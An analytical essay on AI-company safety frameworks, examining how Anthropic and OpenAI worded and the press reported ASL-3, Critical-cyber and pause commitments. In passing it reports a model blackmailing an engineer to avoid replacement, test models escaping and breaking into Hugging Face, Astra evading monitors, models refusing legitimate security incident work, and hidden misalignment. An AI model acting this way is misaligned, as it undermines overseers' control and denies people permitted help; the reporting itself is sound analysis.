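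| TIME | "New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic" | Anthropic "is not entirely certain" that the model poses severe risks | Precaution in the article, but "triggers" suggests a finding |
| Axios | "Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail" | Anthropic was "classifying it as a Level 3", meaning "significantly higher risk" | Finding |

The ASL-3 safeguards on the model's use covered only weapons, as Anthropic had stated, but other coverage gave the wrong reason for them. In a separate test with an invented scenario, the model had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* opened by linking the company's caution to blackmail and escape attempts.

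Anthropic's own statements were easy to misread. The system card lists ASL-3 under "safeguards required for Claude Opus 4", while the announcement leaves open whether the model's abilities "actually require" ASL-3. Both are correct, because the policy required the safeguards as soon as the company could not rule out the danger, but a hurried reader would see a contradiction. When TIME asked Kaplan about a novice trying to make something like COVID, he said "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", but later in the article he said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". An editor could have built a frightening story on the first quote instead of an accurate one on the second.

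### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. The test began on 26 June 2025, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and included Claude Opus 4. None had its safety classifiers switched on.

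Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the difference means little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

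The trial's main weakness is that so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Participants also had just four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, though the researchers say that funders had no authority over the design.

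### Was the precaution a mistake?

A critic of Anthropic could make a reasonable case from these figures. Anthropic had called a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable in its own trial, and the whole range of Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate is below that. The two trials measured different things, but laboratory work is closer to the danger than a written plan is. The evidence now suggests that Claude Opus 4 was probably below the threshold.

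But Anthropic never said otherwise, and it did not have this evidence in May 2025. The hypothetical company above was right to add safeguards at a 10% chance of danger, even though its model would most likely turn out to be safe.

The trial can help the company decide when to remove the safeguards. Suppose "dangerous" means tripling a novice's odds of success. A trial with a 73% chance of detecting such an effect would miss it 27% of the time, and if there were no effect, it would correctly find none about 95% of the time. After a null result, the company's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous should therefore fall from 10% to about 3%. It should fall somewhat further if the AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, as happened here. That is close to the 2% at which the safeguards stop being worth $20 million, so the company would have good reason to consider removing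 them from that model. If "dangerous" means only doubling the odds, the same calculation gives a chance of about 7%, and the company should keep the safeguards.

The question was partly out of date by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. If bad advice largely explains the null result, the result is a poor guide to later models. Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio also doubt that inexperience will prevent misuse for long. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory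 skills. SecureBio isn't a detached observer, since it helped build some of Anthropic's tests.

### Cheap safeguards and a blurred threshold

Another criticism is that a precautionary activation places little burden on a company and lets it avoid saying whether its model has reached the threshold that requires the safeguards. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 at reasonable cost. Outsiders can therefore infer little about the model's danger from the decision to activate the safeguards. Anthropic had also made the standard easier to meet eight days before activating it. In what it called a minor revision, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders that the security did not have to withstand were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

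Leaving it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold matters most when other promises depend on that threshold. In 2023 Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4, the next level up, "by the time we reach ASL-3". The post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company was treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. In the system card, Anthropic had outlined the ASL-4 danger for weapons as substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources, but it called this work preliminary. Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on whether it had "reached" ASL-3, which it had declined to determine.

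Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It later acknowledged that it was instead in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic concluded that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

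These drawbacks are real, but waiting for a clear answer would probably have been worse. Hong and colleagues published nine months after Claude Opus 4 went on sale, and their result was still uncertain. A developer that waited for it would have sold the model without the safeguards in the meantime and been just as unsure afterward. The confusion about linked promises is easier to fix. Anthropic could have stated that any promise tied to reaching ASL-3 had to be met on the day it activated the safeguards, whether or not it ever determined what the model could do.

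## OpenAI's cybersecurity warnings, from December 2025 to the release of Astra

Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without deciding whether the model needed them. OpenAI did the same in August 2026 for a model called Astra. Within a month, it announced that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the higher of the two levels in its framework. It released the model two days later.

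OpenAI issued different kinds of warnings about its models' hacking ability. The first, in December 2025, stated a planning assumption and a forecast in the same sentence. The company took a precaution on 7 August 2026 and made a determination on 1 September. When it released Astra on 3 September, it relied on a second determination, about how well its safeguards worked. Reporters often confused these statements, and OpenAI sometimes did too.

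### The earlier warnings about biology

OpenAI had already gone through a similar sequence with biological weapons. On 18 June 2025, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company wrote, "We expect that upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels". This forecast has no date or probability. OpenAI's o3 model was below the "High" threshold at the time. The headline *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (Axios, 2025) fairly described the company's expectation, though "imminent" is stronger than "upcoming".

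A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer by itself, and treated it as High in biology without announcing that its forecast had come true. OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, gave Fortune (2025) the same explanation. Semafor's headline was *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), though the article's first sentence said "might raise".

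OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the same rating as ChatGPT agent. By November it was routinely treating its new models as High in biology. The forecast had led to this standing precaution, which did not mean OpenAI had found that any of these models had reached the threshold.

### Planning "as though"

In cybersecurity, too, OpenAI forecast High capability before it reported a model at that level. On 19 November 2025, in the *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported that its new coding model did not reach High, but that it expected models to do so "in the near future". Three weeks later, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company wrote that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels". By High it meant a model that could either build a working attack on a well-defended system from a previously unknown flaw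 (a zero-day) or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

The words "as though" make this a planning assumption, and OpenAI assumed only that each model *could* reach High. The forecast is in the first half of the same sentence, where the company expects upcoming models to "continue on this trajectory". Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, a standard kind of hacking exercise, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

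Eight days after the notice, OpenAI reported in its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High. That result would have disproved a prediction that every new model would be High, but it did not undermine the notice as a planning assumption, because OpenAI had prepared for a more dangerous model than GPT-5.2-Codex turned out to be.

Two headlines from December turned OpenAI's statement about a level of capability into one about a level of risk. Coulton (2025), writing for Bloomberg, used "OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk", which keeps the planning assumption. TripleHelix (2025), a moderator on a security forum, reposted a Reuters story as *OpenAI warns new models pose 'high' cybersecurity risk*, which drops the "could" from the story's first sentence. OpenAI's High level describes what a model can do, but the risk also depends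 on who can use the model and what its safeguards stop.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI described this as a precaution, writing that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but "cannot rule out the possibility". On X, however, its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented it as a settled finding, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, quoted the more cautious wording but also reported that OpenAI believed the model had "crossed a new cybersecurity risk threshold". That account is understandable, since Altman had written much the same thing.

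### Was "as though" a forecast in practice?

OpenAI rated a model High eight weeks after the December notice, so anyone who read the notice as a sign that it would soon do so was right. The biology notice had preceded a High rating by only a month. A cynical reader could conclude that OpenAI publishes these notices when it already expects a model to reach the next threshold, and that the exact wording makes no difference.

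There are only two cases, and OpenAI used "as though" in only one of them. Even if such notices led to a High rating within a few months only 40% of the time, two out of two would do so about one time in six. For someone with no prior idea of the rate, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, puts the chance that the next notice will do the same at (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75%. That is a reason to take the next notice seriously, but not to report a High rating as a settled expectation.

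In July 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI itself decided to *treat* a model as High. Planning for a High model makes that decision more likely, because the safeguards are then ready and easy to switch on. A planning assumption can therefore help bring about the rating that seems to confirm it, even if no model has reached the threshold.

The forecast about ability had come true by 1 September 2026 at the latest, when OpenAI placed Astra at the level above High, more than nine months after it had written "in the near future". OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether an earlier model had already reached that level. On 7 August the company wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, at High. In the system card for that month's update to the same model, OpenAI was still "treating" it as High.

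The December notice was evidence that OpenAI expected a High model soon, but it wasn't a forecast. To quote the company's expectation, a reporter could have used the sentence from November.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the previous night that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, based on evaluations it called preliminary. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI was acting as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model met the threshold. It did not estimate how likely Astra was to meet it.

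Engadget's *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns* correctly explained that the company could not say for certain whether Astra was Critical. But on 18 August Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI "had determined" that Astra "presented a 'Critical' cybersecurity risk", two weeks before the company made any such finding. OpenAI's own wording may have contributed to the error. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published that day, said the company had "determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability", and a hurried reader could easily miss the "may".

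On 1 September, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". It had run more benchmarks, and experts had tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The word "believe" leaves some room for error, but the company also called Astra the first model it was "designating at this level". Two days later, in its *Safety overview* (2026) for the release, it called Astra "our first model to reach the Critical level", without that qualification.

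Readers could infer little about this outcome from the phrase "cannot rule out," which OpenAI used for Astra. Astra turned out to be above the threshold, but Anthropic had used the same phrase for Claude Opus 4, which was probably below Anthropic's threshold.

### What OpenAI paused

Several stoppages occurred at different times that summer. Most affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved.

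| What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | From immediately after the Hugging Face incident; OpenAI restored a limited route "fairly quickly" and then cleared other work case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some training for Astra | Two weeks |
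| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold on 18 August; restarted on 28 August |
| Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August until each piece of work complied; a "significant number" were still waiting on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |

A spokesperson told Forlini (2026) that Astra's release also slipped by "a certain number of weeks" (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

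OpenAI paused only the activities that did not meet its new rules, and continued the Astra training that did. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), incorrectly stated that OpenAI "has paused development" of the model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) more accurately described OpenAI and Anthropic as both slowing some work, "but neither is stopping".

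The order of events suggests that OpenAI's two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, not a conditional commitment that the company kept. Fortune encouraged the second reading by reporting the pause alongside the framework's rule for Critical models. *Path to Astra* places the pause after the incident and gives hardening OpenAI's training systems as the reason. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that OpenAI tightened its controls after the incident and found "soon after" that Astra might be Critical. The spokesperson similarly told Forlini that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time over safety.

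OpenAI's explanations have not been entirely consistent. On 18 August it attributed the slowdown to both developments, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Still, the break-in probably caused the two-week pause, and OpenAI might well have paused even without a framework. The restrictions from 7 August are better evidence that the company acts on its rules, because it imposed them on a model that had not harmed anyone. OpenAI said the new security standards in these restrictions brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing being monitored.

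### Did Critical ever bar a release?

OpenAI never presented the Critical level as a reason to withhold Astra permanently. Three days after the August notice, Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the company would eventually release the model. The belief that a dangerous rating rules out release probably comes from the first version of the framework, which had different rules.

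| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the levels measure | Risk, scored once before safeguards and again after them | Capability, with a separate judgement about safeguards |
| Critical in cybersecurity, first test | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects", without human help | Does so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Critical in cybersecurity, second test | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | The same |
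| Further development | Only if the score after safeguards is High or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Release | Only if the score after safeguards is Medium or lower | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model that scored Critical before safeguards, as long as the safeguards brought the score down to Medium. OpenAI suggested that limiting a model to trusted users might be enough to do this. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) explained that there were two scores, but gave the rule as "Only models with a score of 'medium' or below can be deployed", without specifying which score. The rule was still in force in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) restated it for the Paris summit, two months before replacing it.

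The 2025 rule for release is vaguer than the old one. The old Medium level was described specifically enough for outsiders to argue about whether a model met it. In cybersecurity, it covered a model that, for example, more than doubled the speed of skilled attackers on key tasks. OpenAI had also promised to run the same tests on the version with safeguards. The 2025 wording, "sufficiently minimize", has no benchmark, so the decision rests on the judgement of the company's advisers and leaders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, praised the new version's structure but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not said how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

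OpenAI also made the first test for Critical easier to meet, since hardly any model could be shown to break *all* software. Astra might still have counted as Critical under the 2023 version, because the second test is the same in both. According to the AI Lab Watch post, even the 2025 threshold "sounds extremely high". Less than a year and a half after publishing that threshold, OpenAI announced that a model had reached it.

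Whether the company obeyed its 2025 rule on development is harder to judge. In August it told Axios that it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, which *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described as "required by the company's preparedness framework". The rule requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model, but the company had not yet found that Astra was Critical. For models "forecasted to reach" that level, it had promised only additional safeguards during development.

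By the time OpenAI made the finding, it had also written down what safeguards at this level must achieve. They must "robustly prevent" malicious users from carrying out the attacks in the definition, and quickly detect and contain a model that acts without authorization. If this counts as specifying a standard, the obligation to halt ended on the day it would have begun. One could object that Astra acquired its abilities before OpenAI announced them, and that some of its training continued through August. The rule doesn't settle this objection, because OpenAI never stated whether the halt starts when a model reaches the threshold or when the company says it has.

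OpenAI also wrote in April 2025, "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework", and said it would do so before any of its models reached Critical. It was still planning the update on 18 August 2026, and did not mention a new version when it announced its finding about Astra two weeks later. In a separate document on its legal obligations, published that May, OpenAI (2026) described the existing framework as still the foundation of its approach. The words "we expect" make the sentence a forecast, apparently a wrong one, though many readers will have taken it as a promise.

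### Critical capability and the risk that remains

In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI reported a finding about Astra's abilities and said it believed the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The release depended on the finding about safeguards. The two findings are compatible because safeguards can reduce the risk from a model with dangerous abilities.

OpenAI published figures that bear on the second finding. In tests with prompts designed to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Sol therefore failed to refuse 41%, nearly five times Astra's 8.5%. If refusals were the only protection, and the tests resembled real attempts, Astra would be the more dangerous model only if each success with it did at least five times as much harm. That is plausible for a model that can find unknown flaws on its own.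 But OpenAI also added systems to catch misuse and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure.

News reports often merged the two findings. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* first correctly described Critical as a capability threshold, but later reported that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk". That wording suggests OpenAI found its product extremely dangerous and decided to sell it anyway. Fadilpašić (2026) gave the same impression in a TechRadar headline, which said that OpenAI warns about Astra's skill at breaking cybersecurity and "releases it anyway", leaving out the finding about safeguards. Android Central's headline, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, presented that finding as fact.

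There are good reasons to doubt that the remaining risk is small, even though "releases it anyway" is an unfair description of the rules. OpenAI judged its own safeguards by a standard that AI Lab Watch had already found too vague. It also admitted in the *Safety overview* that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the company's monitors. The company responded that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules in the first place.

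Some defenders complained instead that safeguards can be too strict. Forlini reported that Hugging Face had tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the July break-in, but they refused to help, and it turned to a Chinese open-source model. OpenAI conceded that Astra's safeguards would also obstruct some legitimate security work at first.

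## Anthropic's pause commitment and its rewriting in 2026

OpenAI's rule on halting development covers only models at its Critical level. In September 2023, Anthropic published a broader promise to halt development. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, and many people who had relied on it felt betrayed.

### What Anthropic promised

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety rules. Scaling here means making models more capable through more computing power or better methods. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

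The policy included a procedure for pausing. Anthropic would test a model every three months, and also each time its effective compute (a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power) grew fourfold. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, the company would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the model had already passed the danger level, staff would lock down its weights and executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. This promise would have been the best evidence that the company took pausing seriously if outsiders had been able to see its accounts.

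Before each training run, Anthropic would estimate the likelihood of reaching the next safety level, but it specified that these estimates were "not hard commitments".

By May 2025 the promise had more steps. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. In the "unlikely event" that these were inadequate, the company would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

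Every version also described a situation in which Anthropic might go ahead without the full safeguards. The company made that situation sound more likely with each revision.

| Version | When Anthropic might go ahead | How likely it sounded |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | An "extreme emergency" |
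| 2.2, May 2025 | Another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | "Possible at some point in the future" |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A careful developer would have to pause while others carried on with weak safeguards | "Likely enough that we want to prepare for it" |

### The rewrite and the case for it

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards but dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic had also turned some future requirements, such as security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

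Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to the public depends on every developer, so if only the careful ones paused, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research. The company also cited the unclear thresholds it had encountered with Claude Opus 4 and a political climate hostile to regulation. It also said that one company might find it impossible to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would violate the spirit of the policy.

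Karnofsky, who had helped to invent conditional commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) drew on his own experience to argue that the old policy was distorting the company's judgement of its own models. Because a finding of danger could force Anthropic to stop, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think that anyone had made an unreasonable call, but he wanted the pressure gone. His account implies that under any such framework, the more a company would lose by finding that a model has crossed a threshold, the less outsiders can trust a finding that it has not.

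Karnofsky also argued that goals motivate a company only if it can reach them. Anthropic had managed to make its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, but he saw no plausible way to protect the models from state hackers within about two years, short of a pause that might last for years. He did not expect a lone pause to alarm anyone into action, because the evidence of danger was still unclear and he thought people would see the pause as a false alarm. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and had listed some in a private document, but he did not trust himself to turn them into rules in advance.

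### What was "likely enough"?

Anthropic offered the probability judgement in the last row of the table as a reason for changing its plan. The judgement makes more sense as a conditional forecast, that rivals would carry on if Anthropic paused, than as a forecast that one developer will pause while others continue. Karnofsky believed the conditional forecast, and wrote that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. But he also wrote that he did not believe any leading company would pause or slow down much by itself because of a policy like this. If he is right, a pause by one developer alone is unlikely.

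How likely is likely enough? Let q be the chance that rivals would also stop, G the benefit if they did, and L the harm if Anthropic stopped alone. Keeping the promise is worthwhile on average when qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which means when

q > L / (G + L).

If a joint pause would do as much good as a lone pause would do harm (G = L), Anthropic should drop the promise once it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that rivals would carry on. If a joint pause would do four times as much good, the threshold rises to 80%. Anthropic gave no figures, so its wording is consistent with either threshold. The probability matters here because the value of pausing depends on how others respond, whereas it cancelled out for a simple promise to add safeguards.

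The formula also leaves out the cost of going back on one's word, which is what the critics cared about most.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments, but concluded that it had broken promises people relied on and had made future agreements between developers and governments harder. He wrote that there would be "no commitments, only statements of intent" from then on.

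Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, supplied much of the evidence. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus. Some had told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Habryka had thought such protection was impossible and had said so. He wrote that others had believed in it, including people who wanted America to build powerful AI before China and assumed that China could not steal Anthropic's models. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy without that assumption.

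Mowshowitz also quoted Ruben Bloom, who said Anthropic employees had reassured him in 2022 that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI. When it did, Bloom said, the scaling policy became the new reassurance, and "that too has caved".

Anthropic's defenders can argue that it used a power it had openly reserved, since the first policy allowed changes if the board approved them and the company published them before they took effect. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". After the rewrite, he maintained that he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that they would never change.

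This defence is correct about the wording but too narrow. Anthropic had also told readers in 2023 that it expected most updates to be "incremental". Most were, but a reader who relied on that forecast would not have expected Anthropic to drop the policy's most notable commitment. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". So Anthropic did break a promise in the ordinary sense of the word, though that doesn't mean it should have kept it. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed with abandoning it, but wanted the company held to account for having made the promise.

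Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the last. But they pointed out that a real pause would have been a credible sign of danger, whereas publishing a worrying report and releasing the model anyway would not be. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency. They suggested modest promises that Anthropic could have added, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

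### What the current policy commits Anthropic to

Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4, from July, as the latest. Some parts of that version bind the company more than others.

| Part | What Anthropic does in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Company plans | Mostly commits | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons |
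| Industry recommendations | Recommends, without committing to act alone | Protect the most capable models from theft by states |
| Commitments related to competitors | Commits, if rivals are in a certain position | Delay a model until its safeguards match those of careful rivals |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Aims | Get better at breaking its own safeguards than outside testers are |
| Risk Reports | Commits to publish every three to six months, and estimates risk in them | Judge how likely it is that a model has hidden, dangerous aims |

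So Mowshowitz's "no commitments" goes too far, since Anthropic still makes several commitments that an outsider could catch it breaking. But the parts are less clearly separated than they are in the table. In its company plans, Anthropic wrote "We will" above a list that includes testing its safeguards better than its bug bounty does, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding ways around them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the same project as a goal for January 2027, in which the company had "moderate confidence". A journalist could quote the project as a promise from the first document or as a goal with a forecast from the second. Anthropic completed it in October, three months early.

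Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a clearer estimate. The company judged it "very unlikely" that the models covered had unknown severe pervasive misalignment, meaning serious, undetected harmful aims that run through a model's behaviour. It gave four supporting arguments, each with a weaker conclusion. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each made such misalignment "unlikely", and two arguments about how training could produce it reached only "somewhat unlikely".

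Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a 50% estimate. Each of two "unlikely" arguments alone would lower it to 20%, and each of two "somewhat unlikely" arguments alone would lower it to 30%. If all four were independent, together they would lower it to about 1%. If they all rested on the same mistaken assumption, such as that models behave the same way when they know they are being tested, the true figure could be far higher. An outsider who wants to challenge the estimate should therefore ask how much the arguments overlap.

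A forecast can trigger the current policy's threshold for automated AI research, which is met if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at double its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because only the filing concerned future models.

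Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would have needed security against theft by states, which Karnofsky thought unachievable without something like a pause. The old threshold applied to a model's ability, so it might not have stopped Anthropic in November. Still, the company dropped the old rule less than nine months before announcing that it had met the nearest equivalent. Its leaders thought they might soon have to keep the promise when they withdrew it. Karnofsky had written in February that they saw a "reasonable probability" of crossing such thresholds within two years.

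### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy contains what remains of the commitment to delay. It mostly concerns "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon follow, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every rival at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If any rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

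A single careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment to match its rivals. If each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all five were would be only 33%. For the commitment to apply, Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival, and it acknowledged that it often won't have enough information. If Anthropic knew nothing about its rivals, the old policy would have required it to keep its safeguards up or pause, but the new one allows it to continue.

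In the Q&A in his post, Karnofsky described these clauses as a signal of intentions, with little upside or downside. Since April, the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic presented this as a clarification. The statement gives outsiders nothing to enforce, because any company is free to stop selling its own product.

### Was the old policy a "fantasy document"?

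In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for huge oil spills, nuclear accidents and nuclear war. He called some of them "fantasy documents" because they covered disasters that nobody knew how to manage and served mainly to reassure the public that experts were in control. Many of the planners believed in their plans. The oil industry, for example, had a plan for a large spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound, but couldn't get enough equipment to the oil in time when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989.

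Clarke's description fits the upper levels of Anthropic's old policy well. The company had barely defined the safeguards for those levels, and the man who led the rewrite saw no realistic way to build them. Meanwhile, employees cited the policy, apparently in good faith, to reassure people who worried about the company.

The ASL-3 part of the policy did more than provide reassurance. To meet its requirements, Anthropic had to build classifiers, limit how fast data could leave its systems, and coordinate departments that had other priorities. Karnofsky believed the company would not have made its models as hard to misuse without something like the policy. Habryka doubted that this mattered much. He guessed that about ten hours' work would still get past nearly any model's safeguards, though he admitted he had thought about it for only about five hours. Even if he is right, the policy changed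 what hundreds of people did at work.

The new policy is harder to judge. A company writing a fantasy document would be unlikely to admit, as Anthropic does, that it "cannot make guarantees". But Anthropic considers what it can achieve when setting its own Roadmap goals, and then grades itself, so finishing one early is weak evidence of safety. Outside review could make the Risk Reports more than reassurance, but the policy requires it only when a report covering a highly capable model omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, requests it. A review requested by the Trust may stay private.

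### A pause without a promise, and a proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). He argued that the chance of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

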